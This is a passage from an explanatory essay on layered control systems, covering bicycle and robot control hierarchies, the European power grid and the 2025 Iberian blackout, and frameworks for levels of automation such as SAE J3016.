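*T* is how late the correction arrives, and *R* is the number of bits the loop carries per unit of time. The first term is the drift that builds up during the delay, and the second comes from the coarseness of the correction. The model also assumes that a nerve can carry more information only if its signals are slower, so a nerve with a signalling delay of 10 units carries 1 bit per unit of time, and one with a delay of 100 units carries 10 bits.

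A rider feels a bump only when the wheel hits it, but can see a bend in advance. If the rider sees bends 100 time units ahead and bumps are as large as bends, the model gives the following errors for four designs.

| Layer for bumps | Layer for bends | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and crude (delay 4) | Slow and accurate (delay 100) | 7.1 |
| Fast and crude (delay 4) | Fast and crude (delay 4) | 10.3 |
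| Slow and accurate (delay 100) | Slow and accurate (delay 100) | 100.0 |
| Best compromise (delay 5) | Same compromise (delay 5) | 9.8 |

The slow layer is useless against bumps, because the bicycle has drifted far off course by the time the correction arrives. Its delay doesn't matter for bends, which the rider sees early enough. The mixed design outperforms the best pair of identical layers by more than a quarter.

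This advantage is a result of the model. The experiment tested the narrower question of whether the two layers work independently. Four people used a gaming steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. In some trials, a motor pushed the wheel for half a second at a time to imitate bumps. In others, the trail turned at irregular intervals, and the players could see the turns coming. In a third set, both happened. The error with both disturbances was similar to the sum of the errors from each alone, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two.

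In a second experiment, the researchers delayed the wheel's effect, made its steps coarser, or did both. The errors from the delay and the coarser steps again roughly added together, as the formula predicts. The experiment had only four participants, so its support for the formula is modest. The participants also sat still, whereas on a real trail a bump shakes the rider's head and can disturb the view that the planning layer depends on.

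*RRT\*-Guided Dual-Layer PPO Robust Control and Planning for Autonomous Bicycles* gives a more direct comparison of single-layer and two-layer control. It reports tests of a self-riding bicycle whose controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. On stairs with 5 cm steps, the single-layer controller succeeded in 30.4% of attempts and the two-layer one in 99.4%. With 10 cm steps, they succeeded in 17.6% and 97.7%. The two-layer bicycle took between 1.0 and 2.4 seconds longer on average, and on a 20° slope it still failed in about three attempts out of ten. The gap in success on stairs is very large, though a better single-layer design might narrow it.

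### Splitting a problem that is too hard to solve whole

Simon also described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations at random can expect to test about fifty billion billion of them. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can expect to need only about 500 tries, because he can find the setting for one dial at a time.

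Control problems rarely divide neatly into parts, but *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) shows how a designer can still split one. Its example is a small wheeled robot in a square area where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The robot must first visit a circle of radius 0.1 at the centre, and then the upper right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.9. It can be commanded only through its forward speed and turning rate, so it cannot move sideways.

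Solving the task as a single problem means finding a rule that gives both commands for every position and heading. Under that rule, the robot must visit the two regions in the right order, stay inside the area, respect its speed limits and obey the equations of motion. A method that has to handle the logical order of the visits and the continuous motion together soon becomes unworkable for complex robots.

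Matni and colleagues give each layer its own copy of the robot's position. While the copies must agree exactly, the problem is as hard as before. They then relax that requirement, which separates the problem into three.

The top layer handles decision making. It represents the robot's position as a square on a 14-by-14 grid, where the robot can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. A program searches for a sequence of squares that leads to the centre and then to the corner, assuming the robot can carry out any such sequence.

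The middle layer, trajectory planning, turns the centre of each chosen square into a waypoint. It calculates a smooth path that stays within half a square's width of each waypoint in turn, using a simplified model in which the robot can move in any direction. The path covers only a limited time ahead, and the program keeps recalculating it from the robot's measured position. Engineers call this *model predictive control*.

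The bottom layer, feedback control, converts the path into forward speed and turning rate, and corrects the robot when it strays. Its rule is simple enough that in many robots the layer updates its commands more than a thousand times a second.

The real robot cannot follow the path perfectly, because the path comes from a model that can move sideways and the robot cannot. Matni and colleagues therefore tighten the planner's limits. If the feedback layer can keep the robot within 0.05 of the path, the planner has to keep the path at least 0.05 inside the edges of the area.

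Engineers can reuse or replace separate layers one at a time, rather as Hora could with his subassemblies. In experiments that Matni and colleagues describe, the same obstacle-avoidance program worked on a drone and a four-legged robot because it produced only a safe velocity and left each machine's own controllers to achieve it. Researchers also added collision avoidance to a commercial robot arm without access to the manufacturer's built-in controllers.

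This shows that layering can make a hard problem solvable, but not that three is the right number of layers. Matni and colleagues say that deciding how to split a problem is still partly an art, and that engineers have no quantitative method for choosing the number of layers or what information should pass between them. Their derivation also leaves out disturbances and errors in the robot's model. Anatomy fixes the delay in a nerve, but faster computers can solve larger problems without splitting them, so this reason for layering may weaken with time.

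### What layers cost

An upper layer works with a summary that leaves out some details. The squares of the robot's grid cannot match the curved edge of the circle, so the decision layer excludes some positions that would count as a visit. In an office building, a room's average temperature can be right while someone in a cubicle by the window is cold. A controller that receives only the average cannot correct this.

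A plan can also be impossible for the layer below to carry out. In *Layered Multirate Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2025), Stamouli, Tsiamis and colleagues studied this with a simulated robot in a maze. In the planner's model, acceleration can change instantly, but the robot can change its acceleration only gradually, so it strays from the planned path at turns. In one run, the robot entered a forbidden area even though the planned path was safe.

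Their solution is to calculate in advance the farthest the robot can stray from its plan, and then to keep the plan at least that far from every wall. The narrowest corridor in the maze is 0.75 units wide. If the planner updates once a second and the tracking controller twice a second, the robot can stray at most 0.23 units, which leaves a strip 0.29 units wide down the middle of that corridor for the plan. If the tracking controller also updates only once a second, the maximum rises to 0.83 units. No position in the maze is that far from every wall, so the planner can't plan a path.

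The guarantee covers only systems with linear equations and no outside disturbances, and it applies to the robot's position only at the moments when the planner updates. Because of the safety margin, the planner must also reject some starting points and routes that the robot might have managed.

Another approach is to put the same safety limit in two layers. Matni and colleagues describe a test in which a four-legged robot walked across stepping stones. The robot did not miss a stone in 140 steps when the limit was in both the planning layer and the fast control layer. It missed five times with the limit only in the fast layer and six times with the limit only in the planning layer. The numbers are small, but each layer seems to have prevented mistakes that the other did not.

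Faults can also cross from one layer to another. Suppose a delivery robot measures distance by counting wheel turns, and its wheels have worn down to 95% of their original diameter. When the count reaches 20 metres, the robot has travelled only 19. The planner then directs it to turn left through a doorway that is still a metre ahead, and it drives into the wall. A repairer who tested the two programs separately would find nothing wrong with either, because the feedback layer followed its path exactly according to the wheel count, and the planner produced a correct route from the position it received. Hora's subassemblies make a fault quick to find only when it shows up in the part that contains it.

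Nakahira and colleagues point out that every layer takes resources to build and maintain, and that a system well adapted to one kind of disturbance can become more fragile to another. So layers are worth having only where their benefits outweigh these drawbacks. A simple thermostat in a small house may not need any.

None of the four reasons requires one of the layers to be human. In the wheeled robot, programs run every layer, including the top one, which makes the decisions. Under Ashby's law, a response counts the same whether a person or a machine produces it, and a slow, accurate planner can be a computer or a brain. A person may still be the best source of a response that a machine lacks, but the reason to include one is then the machine's limitation rather than the layered structure.

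## Two layered systems in detail: the power grid and the autonomous robot

Unlike the wheeled robot, most working systems have people in at least some layers. In the European power grid, it is easy to see which layers these are, because the grid's rules set a response time for each one. Autonomous robots have similar layers of fast and slow control, but their designers disagree about how one layer should direct another.

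### How the grid replaces a lost generator

Most of mainland Europe shares one alternating-current network that runs at 50 cycles a second (50 Hz). If customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls everywhere on the network.

Suppose a nuclear reactor supplying 1,500 MW shuts down without warning. For the first moments, the missing power comes from the motion of the turbines and generators that are still running. These are heavy and spin in step with the grid, and they slow down as they give up energy. If they store energy *E* and the grid has lost power *P*, the frequency *f* starts to change at the rate

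d*f*/d*t* = −*fP* / 2*E*.

With 1,200 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a plausible figure for the continent, the frequency initially falls by about 0.03 Hz a second. This *inertia* has no sensor or controller, and in the terms of Ashby's law it is buffering.

*Primary control* stops the fall. Each participating power station has a governor, a controller that measures the local frequency and changes the station's output in proportion to the error. Batteries can do the same electronically. Under European rules, 3,000 MW of this reserve is spread across the continent. When the frequency is 0.2 Hz off, half the reserve must be in use within 15 seconds and all of it within 30. The governors together therefore have a gain of 15,000 MW per hertz. After an initial dip, the frequency settles at about 49.9 Hz, where the error of 0.1 Hz brings in exactly 1,500 MW. As in the cruise control, some error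 has to remain to keep the extra power flowing.

*Secondary control* removes this error. A central computer in each control area, usually a country, changes the targets of selected power stations. The area that lost the reactor should make up the loss, so the computer calculates

area error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *K*(*f* − 50),

where *K* is the area's own share of the primary gain. Suppose the area with the reactor has a *K* of 3,000 MW per hertz. At 49.9 Hz its own governors supply 300 MW and the rest of the continent sends 1,200 MW, so its error is −1,200 − 300 = −1,500 MW, the size of the loss. A neighbour with the same *K* is exporting 300 MW more than scheduled, and its error is 300 − 300 = 0. Its computer correctly does nothing.

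The governors and the central computer form a cascade. Primary reserves have 30 seconds to reach full output, and secondary reserves have five minutes. This tenfold difference is at the slow end of the range Skogestad recommends for an outer loop.

People become involved at the next layer. While the reserves are covering for the reactor, less reserve power is available for another failure, so control-room staff call on *tertiary* reserves to free up those already in use. Tertiary reserves take up to 12.5 minutes to deliver in full, and slower replacement reserves take up to half an hour. Staff decide how much to request, and in many countries a shared European program selects the cheapest offers.

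Dispatch, the layer above these reserves, determines which power stations run. Auction programs match bids and offers from companies. The grid operator's staff then check that the resulting schedule is safe, and they can change it. Planning the grid takes years.

| Layer | Task | Response time | Input | Machine or person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Slow the change in frequency | Immediate | The imbalance itself | Spinning machines, with no controller |
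| Primary control | Stop the change | 30 seconds | Frequency at each power station | Machine |
| Secondary control | Restore frequency and scheduled exports | 5 minutes | Frequency and flows between areas | Machine |
| Tertiary control | Free the faster reserves | 12.5 minutes | Remaining and forecast imbalance | Person, with programs selecting offers |
| Dispatch | Schedule the power stations | 15 minutes to a day | Bids, forecasts and limits of the lines | Programs, traders and control-room staff |
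| Planning | Choose new lines and equipment | Years | Studies of future demand and supply | Person |

As a further protection, relays automatically start to disconnect customers in blocks if the frequency falls to about 49 Hz.

### Voltage is a separate problem

Every power station on the continent can help correct the frequency, but voltage is local, so a generator in Denmark cannot lower a high voltage in Granada.

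Grid operators control voltage mainly through *reactive power*, measured in megavars (Mvar), which flows back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing lasting work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so voltages tend to rise then. A *shunt reactor*, which is a large coil, absorbs it.

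A generator can regulate voltage by feedback, absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises. In Spain in 2025, large conventional power stations had to do this, but wind and solar plants kept a fixed ratio of reactive to ordinary power, known as a fixed *power factor*. At a power factor of 0.98, a solar plant producing 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10 Mvar, even if the voltage is already too high. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, calls the practice unusual and says that almost all grids with a lot of renewable power gave it up ten to twenty years ago. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.

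The Spanish plants could have done better, as EPRI (2025) noted in an earlier presentation that the rules had long required most renewable plants to be capable of voltage control, but the operator had not used that capability. The following division of work comes from the review and ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation by the association of European grid operators.

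| Means of controlling voltage in Spain | Operation in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Large conventional generators | Automatic, in response to voltage |
| Wind and solar plants | Automatic, but at a fixed power factor |
| A few electronic converters, all in the north | Automatic |
| Transformer settings | Some automatic, some manual |
| Shunt reactors | Almost all manual |
| Switching lines in and out | Manual |

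### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a summary of the official investigation, calls it the most severe blackout on the European grid in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage. The panel of 49 experts found no single cause.

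Some of the conditions arose from decisions the day before. On the evening of 27 April, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, replaced it overnight but concluded, after checking the system in the morning, that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. According to EPRI, fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for 28 April than for any earlier day of 2025.

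Between 12:03 and 12:22, power on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Control-room staff in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure. They reduced Spain's exports, put more lines into service and fixed the power on a direct-current link between the countries. These actions helped one control loop but disturbed another. The swings died down, but each line now carried less power, and the voltage rose. Red Eléctrica (2025) defended the fixed-power setting, saying it had damped such swings well for years. EPRI holds that the measures reduced the swings without removing their cause.

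Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which draws on the panel's report, describes what happened next. Starting at 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. At a power factor of 0.98, that would have removed about 100 Mvar of reactive power absorption. Another 208 MW from smaller wind and solar units ramped down or disconnected. The voltage rose further, and protective relays began to disconnect whole groups of plants.

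| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
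| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting |

Each disconnection removed more absorption, which raised the voltage and set off further disconnections. The last export ended 27 seconds after the loss of the transformer, which is less time than primary control has to reach full output. Secondary control has five minutes, so it could contribute very little.

The transformer near Granada disconnected while the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below even Portugal's stricter limit of 420 kV. EPRI suggests that the 220 kV side could still have been above its own limit, because the device that adjusts a transformer's ratio works in slow mechanical steps and the voltage in places rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds. Elsewhere, Spanish rules left little margin, since they allowed the grid to reach 435 kV but required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage.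 The panel also found relays set lower than the rules required, some of which acted without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was in use. Staff had disconnected some minutes earlier because the swings had pulled the voltage too low. Reconnecting them required a decision and a manual operation, and there was no time for either. pv magazine, citing the final report, adds that operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying.

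By then, staff had already made more than a hundred switching actions affecting voltage that morning. Computer tools that check grid safety typically run every five or ten minutes, so a quick series of actions can leave operators relying on an outdated analysis. EPRI also cites recordings in which operators discussed a shortage of voltage-controlling generators in the south and named the market's price order as an obstacle to starting more. The recordings do not show whether the operators believed they had the authority to depart from that order.

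The automatic layers did no better. Several large conventional generators fell short of the required reactive power, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Customer disconnection worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation. In an overvoltage, it can raise the voltage further because it leaves lines more lightly loaded. According to passages of the final report quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of the European grid. The panel's simulations indicate, however, that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

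Automatic reactors would therefore probably have helped. France already has automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this kind. In Sweden in 2022, a seven-second fault made 35 such devices switch in quick succession, and EPRI credits them with helping to prevent a collapse. Automatic switching needs careful design, because devices that react to one another can switch too often or overcorrect the voltage.

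Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended replacing manual switching of shunt reactors with automatic control. The panel also called for generators to regulate voltage wherever possible, for a Spanish voltage limit of 420 kV, for checks on relay settings, and for emergency schemes that react to fast voltage changes. These recommendations are voluntary. Spain had already revised its operating procedure on 12 June 2025 so that renewable plants could contribute to voltage control, pv Europe reports.

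Most of these measures move a fast task from people to machines or correct a machine that people had set up badly. Others concern the staff. The panel wanted operators, distribution companies and generators to practise restoration together and to test whether power stations can start without outside power, both at least every three years.

### Robots whose upper layers interrupt

A mobile robot also has to combine fast reactions with slow planning. In the early 1980s, most designers arranged the work as a series of steps. The robot sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, made a plan, carried it out and moved its motors. Every step had to work before the robot could do anything.

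In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985), published in a journal in 1986, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed dividing a robot's control system into layers that each connect sensors to motors and produce a complete behaviour. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 explores and level 3 builds maps. The highest layer, level 7, would reason about how objects behave and change the robot's plans accordingly.

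Level 0 consists of a few small programs that run side by side. One turns readings from twelve sonar sensors into a map of nearby obstacles. Another stops the motors if something is straight ahead. A third treats every obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, which falls with the fifth power of distance, so an object twice as far away pushes 1/32 as hard. If the total force is large enough, the robot moves away.

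Level 1 adds a program that picks a new heading about every ten seconds and another that adjusts that heading to avoid obstacles. The resulting command *suppresses* the level 0 command, meaning that it replaces that command at the input of the motor program for a set time. A related operation, *inhibition*, blocks a message without replacing it. Level 0 keeps running throughout, so if level 1 stops producing commands, the suppression expires and the robot goes back to moving away from obstacles.

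Suppression is a form of switching or blocking, in the terms used earlier for higher-order control. Brooks's upper layers also set some targets, since the level 2 path planner sends headings to the level 1 avoidance program.

The design protects the robot if an upper layer stops sending signals, but an upper layer can still cause harm when it interferes with the layers below. Level 2 takes control of the motors by blocking several of the lower connections for about two seconds, during which the robot cannot move away from an approaching object. Anyone who adds a layer therefore has to understand the wiring below it well enough to choose which connections to block and for how long.

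Brooks wanted robots that could survive for months and do useful work among people without human help or advice. In 1985 he had tested only levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2, on a simulated robot with errors of up to 5% in its turns and forward movements. The robot wandered without hitting anything, came close to two goals it was given, and then returned to wandering.

### Robots whose upper layers send goals

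A robot that only wanders and avoids obstacles needs little memory or planning. For longer tasks, several groups arrived at a three-layer design, which Gat described in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). A *controller* runs fast feedback loops, such as one that follows a wall. A *sequencer* selects which loop to run next and detects when one has failed. A *deliberator* does slow work, such as planning a route, and passes the result to the sequencer.

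The three layers, all of them programs, also use different inputs. The controller works mostly from current sensor readings, the sequencer also uses a record of what has happened so far, and the deliberator uses predictions. The controller must respond many times a second, while the deliberator can take as long as the situation allows.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed a control hierarchy with more layers. *Hierarchical Control for Robots in an Automated Factory* (Albus, Barbera and colleagues, 1983) describes a tree in which every module has one superior and breaks each goal it receives into smaller ones. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) extends the idea to unmanned army vehicles and gives an example with eight levels.

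| Level | Task | Updates about every | Plans ahead | Map range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. Battalion | Assign operations to companies | 2 hours | 24 hours | 100 km |
| 7. Company | Assign tasks to platoons | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 30 km |
| 6. Platoon | Plan movements of sections | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 10 km |
| 5. Section | Coordinate nearby vehicles | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 2 km |
| 4. Vehicle | Choose waypoints and objects to track | 5 seconds | 1 minute | 500 m |
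| 3. Subsystem | Find a path free of obstacles | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds | 50 m |
| 2. Primitive | Set speed, steering and acceleration | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 5 m |
| 1. Servo | Drive each motor | 0.005 seconds | 0.05 seconds | None; readings from single sensors |

Most plans contain about ten steps, so no level has to handle a wide area in fine detail. The vehicle level might send the driving subsystem a waypoint five seconds away. That subsystem finds a path around a ditch, the primitive level turns the path into speeds and steering angles, and the servo level drives the motors.

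Information also travels upwards. The servo level corrects a wheel slip, but an error that the lower levels cannot correct goes to a higher level, which may change the plan or the goal. A Brooks robot also keeps its fast reactions at the bottom, but its lower layers have their own standing purposes, whereas in 4D/RCS most purposes come from higher levels.

Machines run the three lowest levels of an unmanned vehicle. At any higher level, a unit can be either a program or a person with the same duties, which suited an army that already had a chain of command. The scheme is a reference model, and Albus and colleagues give the numbers for a battalion only as an illustration. They explain how to organise such a force but do not report testing one.

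### Slow models and fast policies

Many recent robots are similarly split into a slow part and a fast part, but neural networks now do the work of several layers. The slow part is a *vision-language model*, a network that is trained on images and text and can interpret an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink". The fast part is a *policy*, a smaller network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements.

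*Helix* (2025), from the robotics company Figure, describes a humanoid robot controlled by two models. The slow model has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and updates 7 to 9 times a second, while the fast model has 80 million and updates 200 times a second. The fast model therefore issues about 25 commands for each new message it receives from the slow one. Figure delayed these messages during training to match the delay on the real robot. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), the slow model updates 10 times a second and the fast model 120 times.

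Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) divides the work between a large model in a data centre and a small one on the robot. The system takes about a quarter of a second to turn a camera image into new movements, but each response contains a short series of movements, so the robot still receives 50 commands a second. In January 2026, Figure added a third network beneath the two already controlling its humanoid. The new network keeps the robot balanced and updates 1,000 times a second.

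The layers in Helix run at speeds similar to those in 4D/RCS, but the messages between them are different. The vehicle level in 4D/RCS sends waypoints, which an engineer can plot on a map and compare with the path the vehicle took. The slow model in Helix sends a list of numbers whose meaning comes from the two networks' training. If the robot picks up the wrong cup, an engineer cannot tell which layer made the mistake just by reading the message.

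Some designs keep a readable layer on top. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) presents a reasoning model for jobs such as navigating a complex building or reading a pressure gauge. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes its successor, which organises tasks and coordinates several robots. Hansen and Xu stress that such a model also has to keep up with events around the robot.

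Robot performance is improving quickly. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced models that control a humanoid's whole body, but noted that most robots still followed fixed programs or had a person steering them remotely. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* pointed out that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

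Even a low failure rate matters in a factory. A robot that handled 95% of parts correctly would still fail on one part in 20, and the factory would need a way to deal with each failure.

General-purpose language models can also control robots, although nobody designed them mainly for that. How well they do depends heavily on the layer they occupy. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but the same models could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. Speed is part of the reason. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, attributes long delays between commands to slow reasoning and limited internet speed. A fast controller underneath can keep the robot upright during those delays.

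### Where people sit

In both systems, people work at lower layers as well as at the top. The table shows where they work by time scale. It leaves out the staffing of driverless vehicles, which needs separate evidence.

| Time scale | Power grid | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Nobody | Nobody in normal running; in 4D/RCS an operator can take over a single motor |
| Seconds to five minutes | Nobody for frequency; staff for Spain's shunt reactors | Usually nobody; an operator can steer through a difficult spot |
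| Minutes to a day | Staff request reserves, check schedules and switch lines | People give tasks, change priorities and deal with failures |
| Months to years | People write the rules, choose relay settings and plan new equipment | People design, train, test and repair the robot |

Switching the shunt reactors by hand put people in a layer where the work can be too fast for human reactions. France switches them automatically, which shows that people were in this layer because of a choice about equipment, not because the grid's physics required it. Restoring the grid after the collapse is harder to automate. Staff in Spain restarted it from power stations that could start on their own and from the lines to France and Morocco. Several attempts failed, and some companies lost their voice links. Portugal had its grid back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain at about 4:00.

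People also supply a trained robot's lowest-level movements, but they do so in advance. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist explains that somebody steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and engineers then train a model on the recordings. When the robot works, its fast layer uses that person's skill, even if the person is no longer present.

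4D/RCS also lets a vehicle keep planning when it loses radio contact with its commanders. Each vehicle carries *surrogate* copies of its section, platoon and company levels. During the outage, these programs estimate what the commanders would order and plan accordingly. When contact returns, a commander can change the plan at whichever level has the problem.

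## What "fully automatic" means and what counts as human control

Whether a machine that looks fully automatic needs people depends on the task, the conditions and the kind of help in question. An army vehicle can keep planning after it loses radio contact, but engineers designed it, mechanics service it and commanders chose its mission.

### Task, envelope and period

A system is *automatic* for a task if, once started, it does the task by itself. A thermostat is automatic for holding a temperature but not for choosing one. A system's *operating envelope* is the range of conditions it was designed and tested for. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues point out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that a home thermostat used as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica would be outside its envelope.

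A system is *fully automatic* for a given task, range of conditions and period if nobody has to do any part of the task during that period while conditions stay within that range. A lift is fully automatic for carrying passengers between floors, but not for freeing them when it gets stuck. A furnace may be fully automatic over one winter but not over thirty years, because it will need attention in that time.

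Engineers have to state the envelope in advance. If they could change it after every failure, any machine would count as fully automatic. For example, if a car crashed at every bend, they could say it was meant only for straight roads.

Some engineers avoid the word *autonomous*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard known as J3016, rejects it for two reasons. First, a car that relies on outside parties for important functions is cooperative rather than autonomous. Second, even the most advanced driving system does not govern itself, because it follows its algorithms and its users' commands. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses the word for any capability that people delegate to a machine.

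In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Wheeler treats autonomy as a matter of degree. Following Margaret Boden, he considers how far experience has shaped a machine's behaviour, how far that behaviour arises within the machine rather than from an outside design, and how far the machine can examine and modify its own rules. In the most demanding sense, an autonomous agent would also form its own plan of life. An ordinary thermostat has none of these properties, but it is still fully automatic at its task.

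### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". *Self-sufficiency* is a machine's ability to do its task without help, and *self-directedness* is its freedom from outside direction. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other.

NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a mistake could have had such serious consequences. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, as when a driver falls asleep in a car that can only keep its lane and speed. If an operator has to steer a bomb-disposal robot's every movement, the robot has little ability or freedom to act by itself, and the burden falls on the operator. Even a machine with a lot of both can cause trouble if the people around it can't tell what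 it is doing or will do next.

How self-directed a machine is depends largely on what people permit it to do, and they can withdraw that permission without altering the machine. So a robot that has an operator may still be able to work alone. The operator may be there because a law, an insurer or a cautious manager requires one.

A machine that directs itself less is not always under more human control, because another machine may be directing it. For example, a window contact can keep a furnace off.

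### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They set out ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1 the person decides everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer goes from listing options to selecting one, but the person can ignore it. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns afterwards. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

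Suppose a submersible has found a lost instrument on the seabed. At level 5, its computer would propose a grip and wait for the operator's approval. At level 6, it would announce the grip and close the claw half a minute later unless the operator pressed stop.

J3016 defines six levels of driving automation by who does each part of the driving. The driving task includes steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to it, but not choosing a destination or when to travel. The *fallback* is what happens when the system fails or is about to leave its operating envelope.

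| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
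| 5. Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Levels 4 and 5, the system's fallback might be to pull onto the shoulder, turn on the hazard lights and summon roadside help. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4, as Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

For a Level 5 car, "unlimited" means that it must cope with any road and weather in its region that a typically skilled driver could manage. In a white-out, it may pull over and wait. Someone still has to choose the destination, and a person or organisation may have to check that the car is fit to drive before engaging the system.

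A Level 4 or 5 vehicle may have a remote assistant who advises it. But SAE International classifies the system as Level 3 if it sometimes relies on a remote person to carry out the fallback. The level therefore depends on who must respond to a failure, not on how many people work in the control centre.

### The case against levels, and the replies

The Defense Science Board reviewed a series of military studies on levels of autonomy and recommended that the Pentagon abandon the concept. One reason was that a mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and people and computers may share each one differently. A drone might fly between waypoints by itself and propose a new route for its pilot to approve, while another person points the camera. These functions could be at levels 7, 5 and 1 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so no single level describes the whole drone.

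The Board also objected that officials had turned the levels into a roadmap, treating each level as the next thing to build. This drew money towards machine functions and away from what people and machines could achieve together. The resulting designs were brittle, and the armed forces had to add staff to make up for their shortcomings. Presenting full autonomy as the highest level also encouraged commanders' fears of computers out of control.

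According to the Board, Sheridan intended his levels only as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. The Board proposed that designers instead specify who performs each function, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and how this changes between phases of a mission. Designers would also have to state the trade-offs, such as accepting more failures in unfamiliar situations to get more precise results in familiar ones.

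Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels do not form a consistent order. It is unclear whether a machine with low self-sufficiency and high self-directedness belongs above or below a machine with the opposite profile.

J3016 avoids several of these problems. It assigns a level to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 4 while parking itself. It also uses the numbers as names and does not rank them. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades, and SAE International notes that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is technically harder to build. The standard acknowledges that its single scale combines the division of work with the width of the envelope, which are separate things. To describe a feature accurately, a manufacturer has to state both its level and its envelope.

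*J3016*'s supporters value it most as a shared language. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) credits it with giving engineers common terms and later expanding to recognise human roles. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, examined how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use it. They found that it often doesn't match what these groups understand and need, but that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. Designers in other fields still borrow from it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the levels to company software, which returns to an earlier stable state where a car would pull over.

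However, *Toward AI standardization* (2025) rightly objects that J3016 clarifies who is primarily responsible for controlling the vehicle but not how the person and the system interact in real time, for example when a driver has to take over. The levels record the role a designer has assigned, whether or not anyone is performing it, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over.

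The Board and the defenders of J3016 mostly have different uses in mind. A traffic law or an owner's manual has to state briefly who must respond when the system fails, and a level is enough for that. The designer of a drone needs to know who does each function, which a single number doesn't show. The number also leaves out most of what matters for deciding whether automatic systems need people, because much of the human work takes place outside the driving task.

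### What people do to an automatic system

The human work comes down to nine jobs, which the table illustrates with the heating of a block of flats.

| Job | Example | Effect on the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Design it | An engineer chooses the sensor and the switching rule | Creates it |
| Set its goals | A tenant chooses 20°C | Sets its target |
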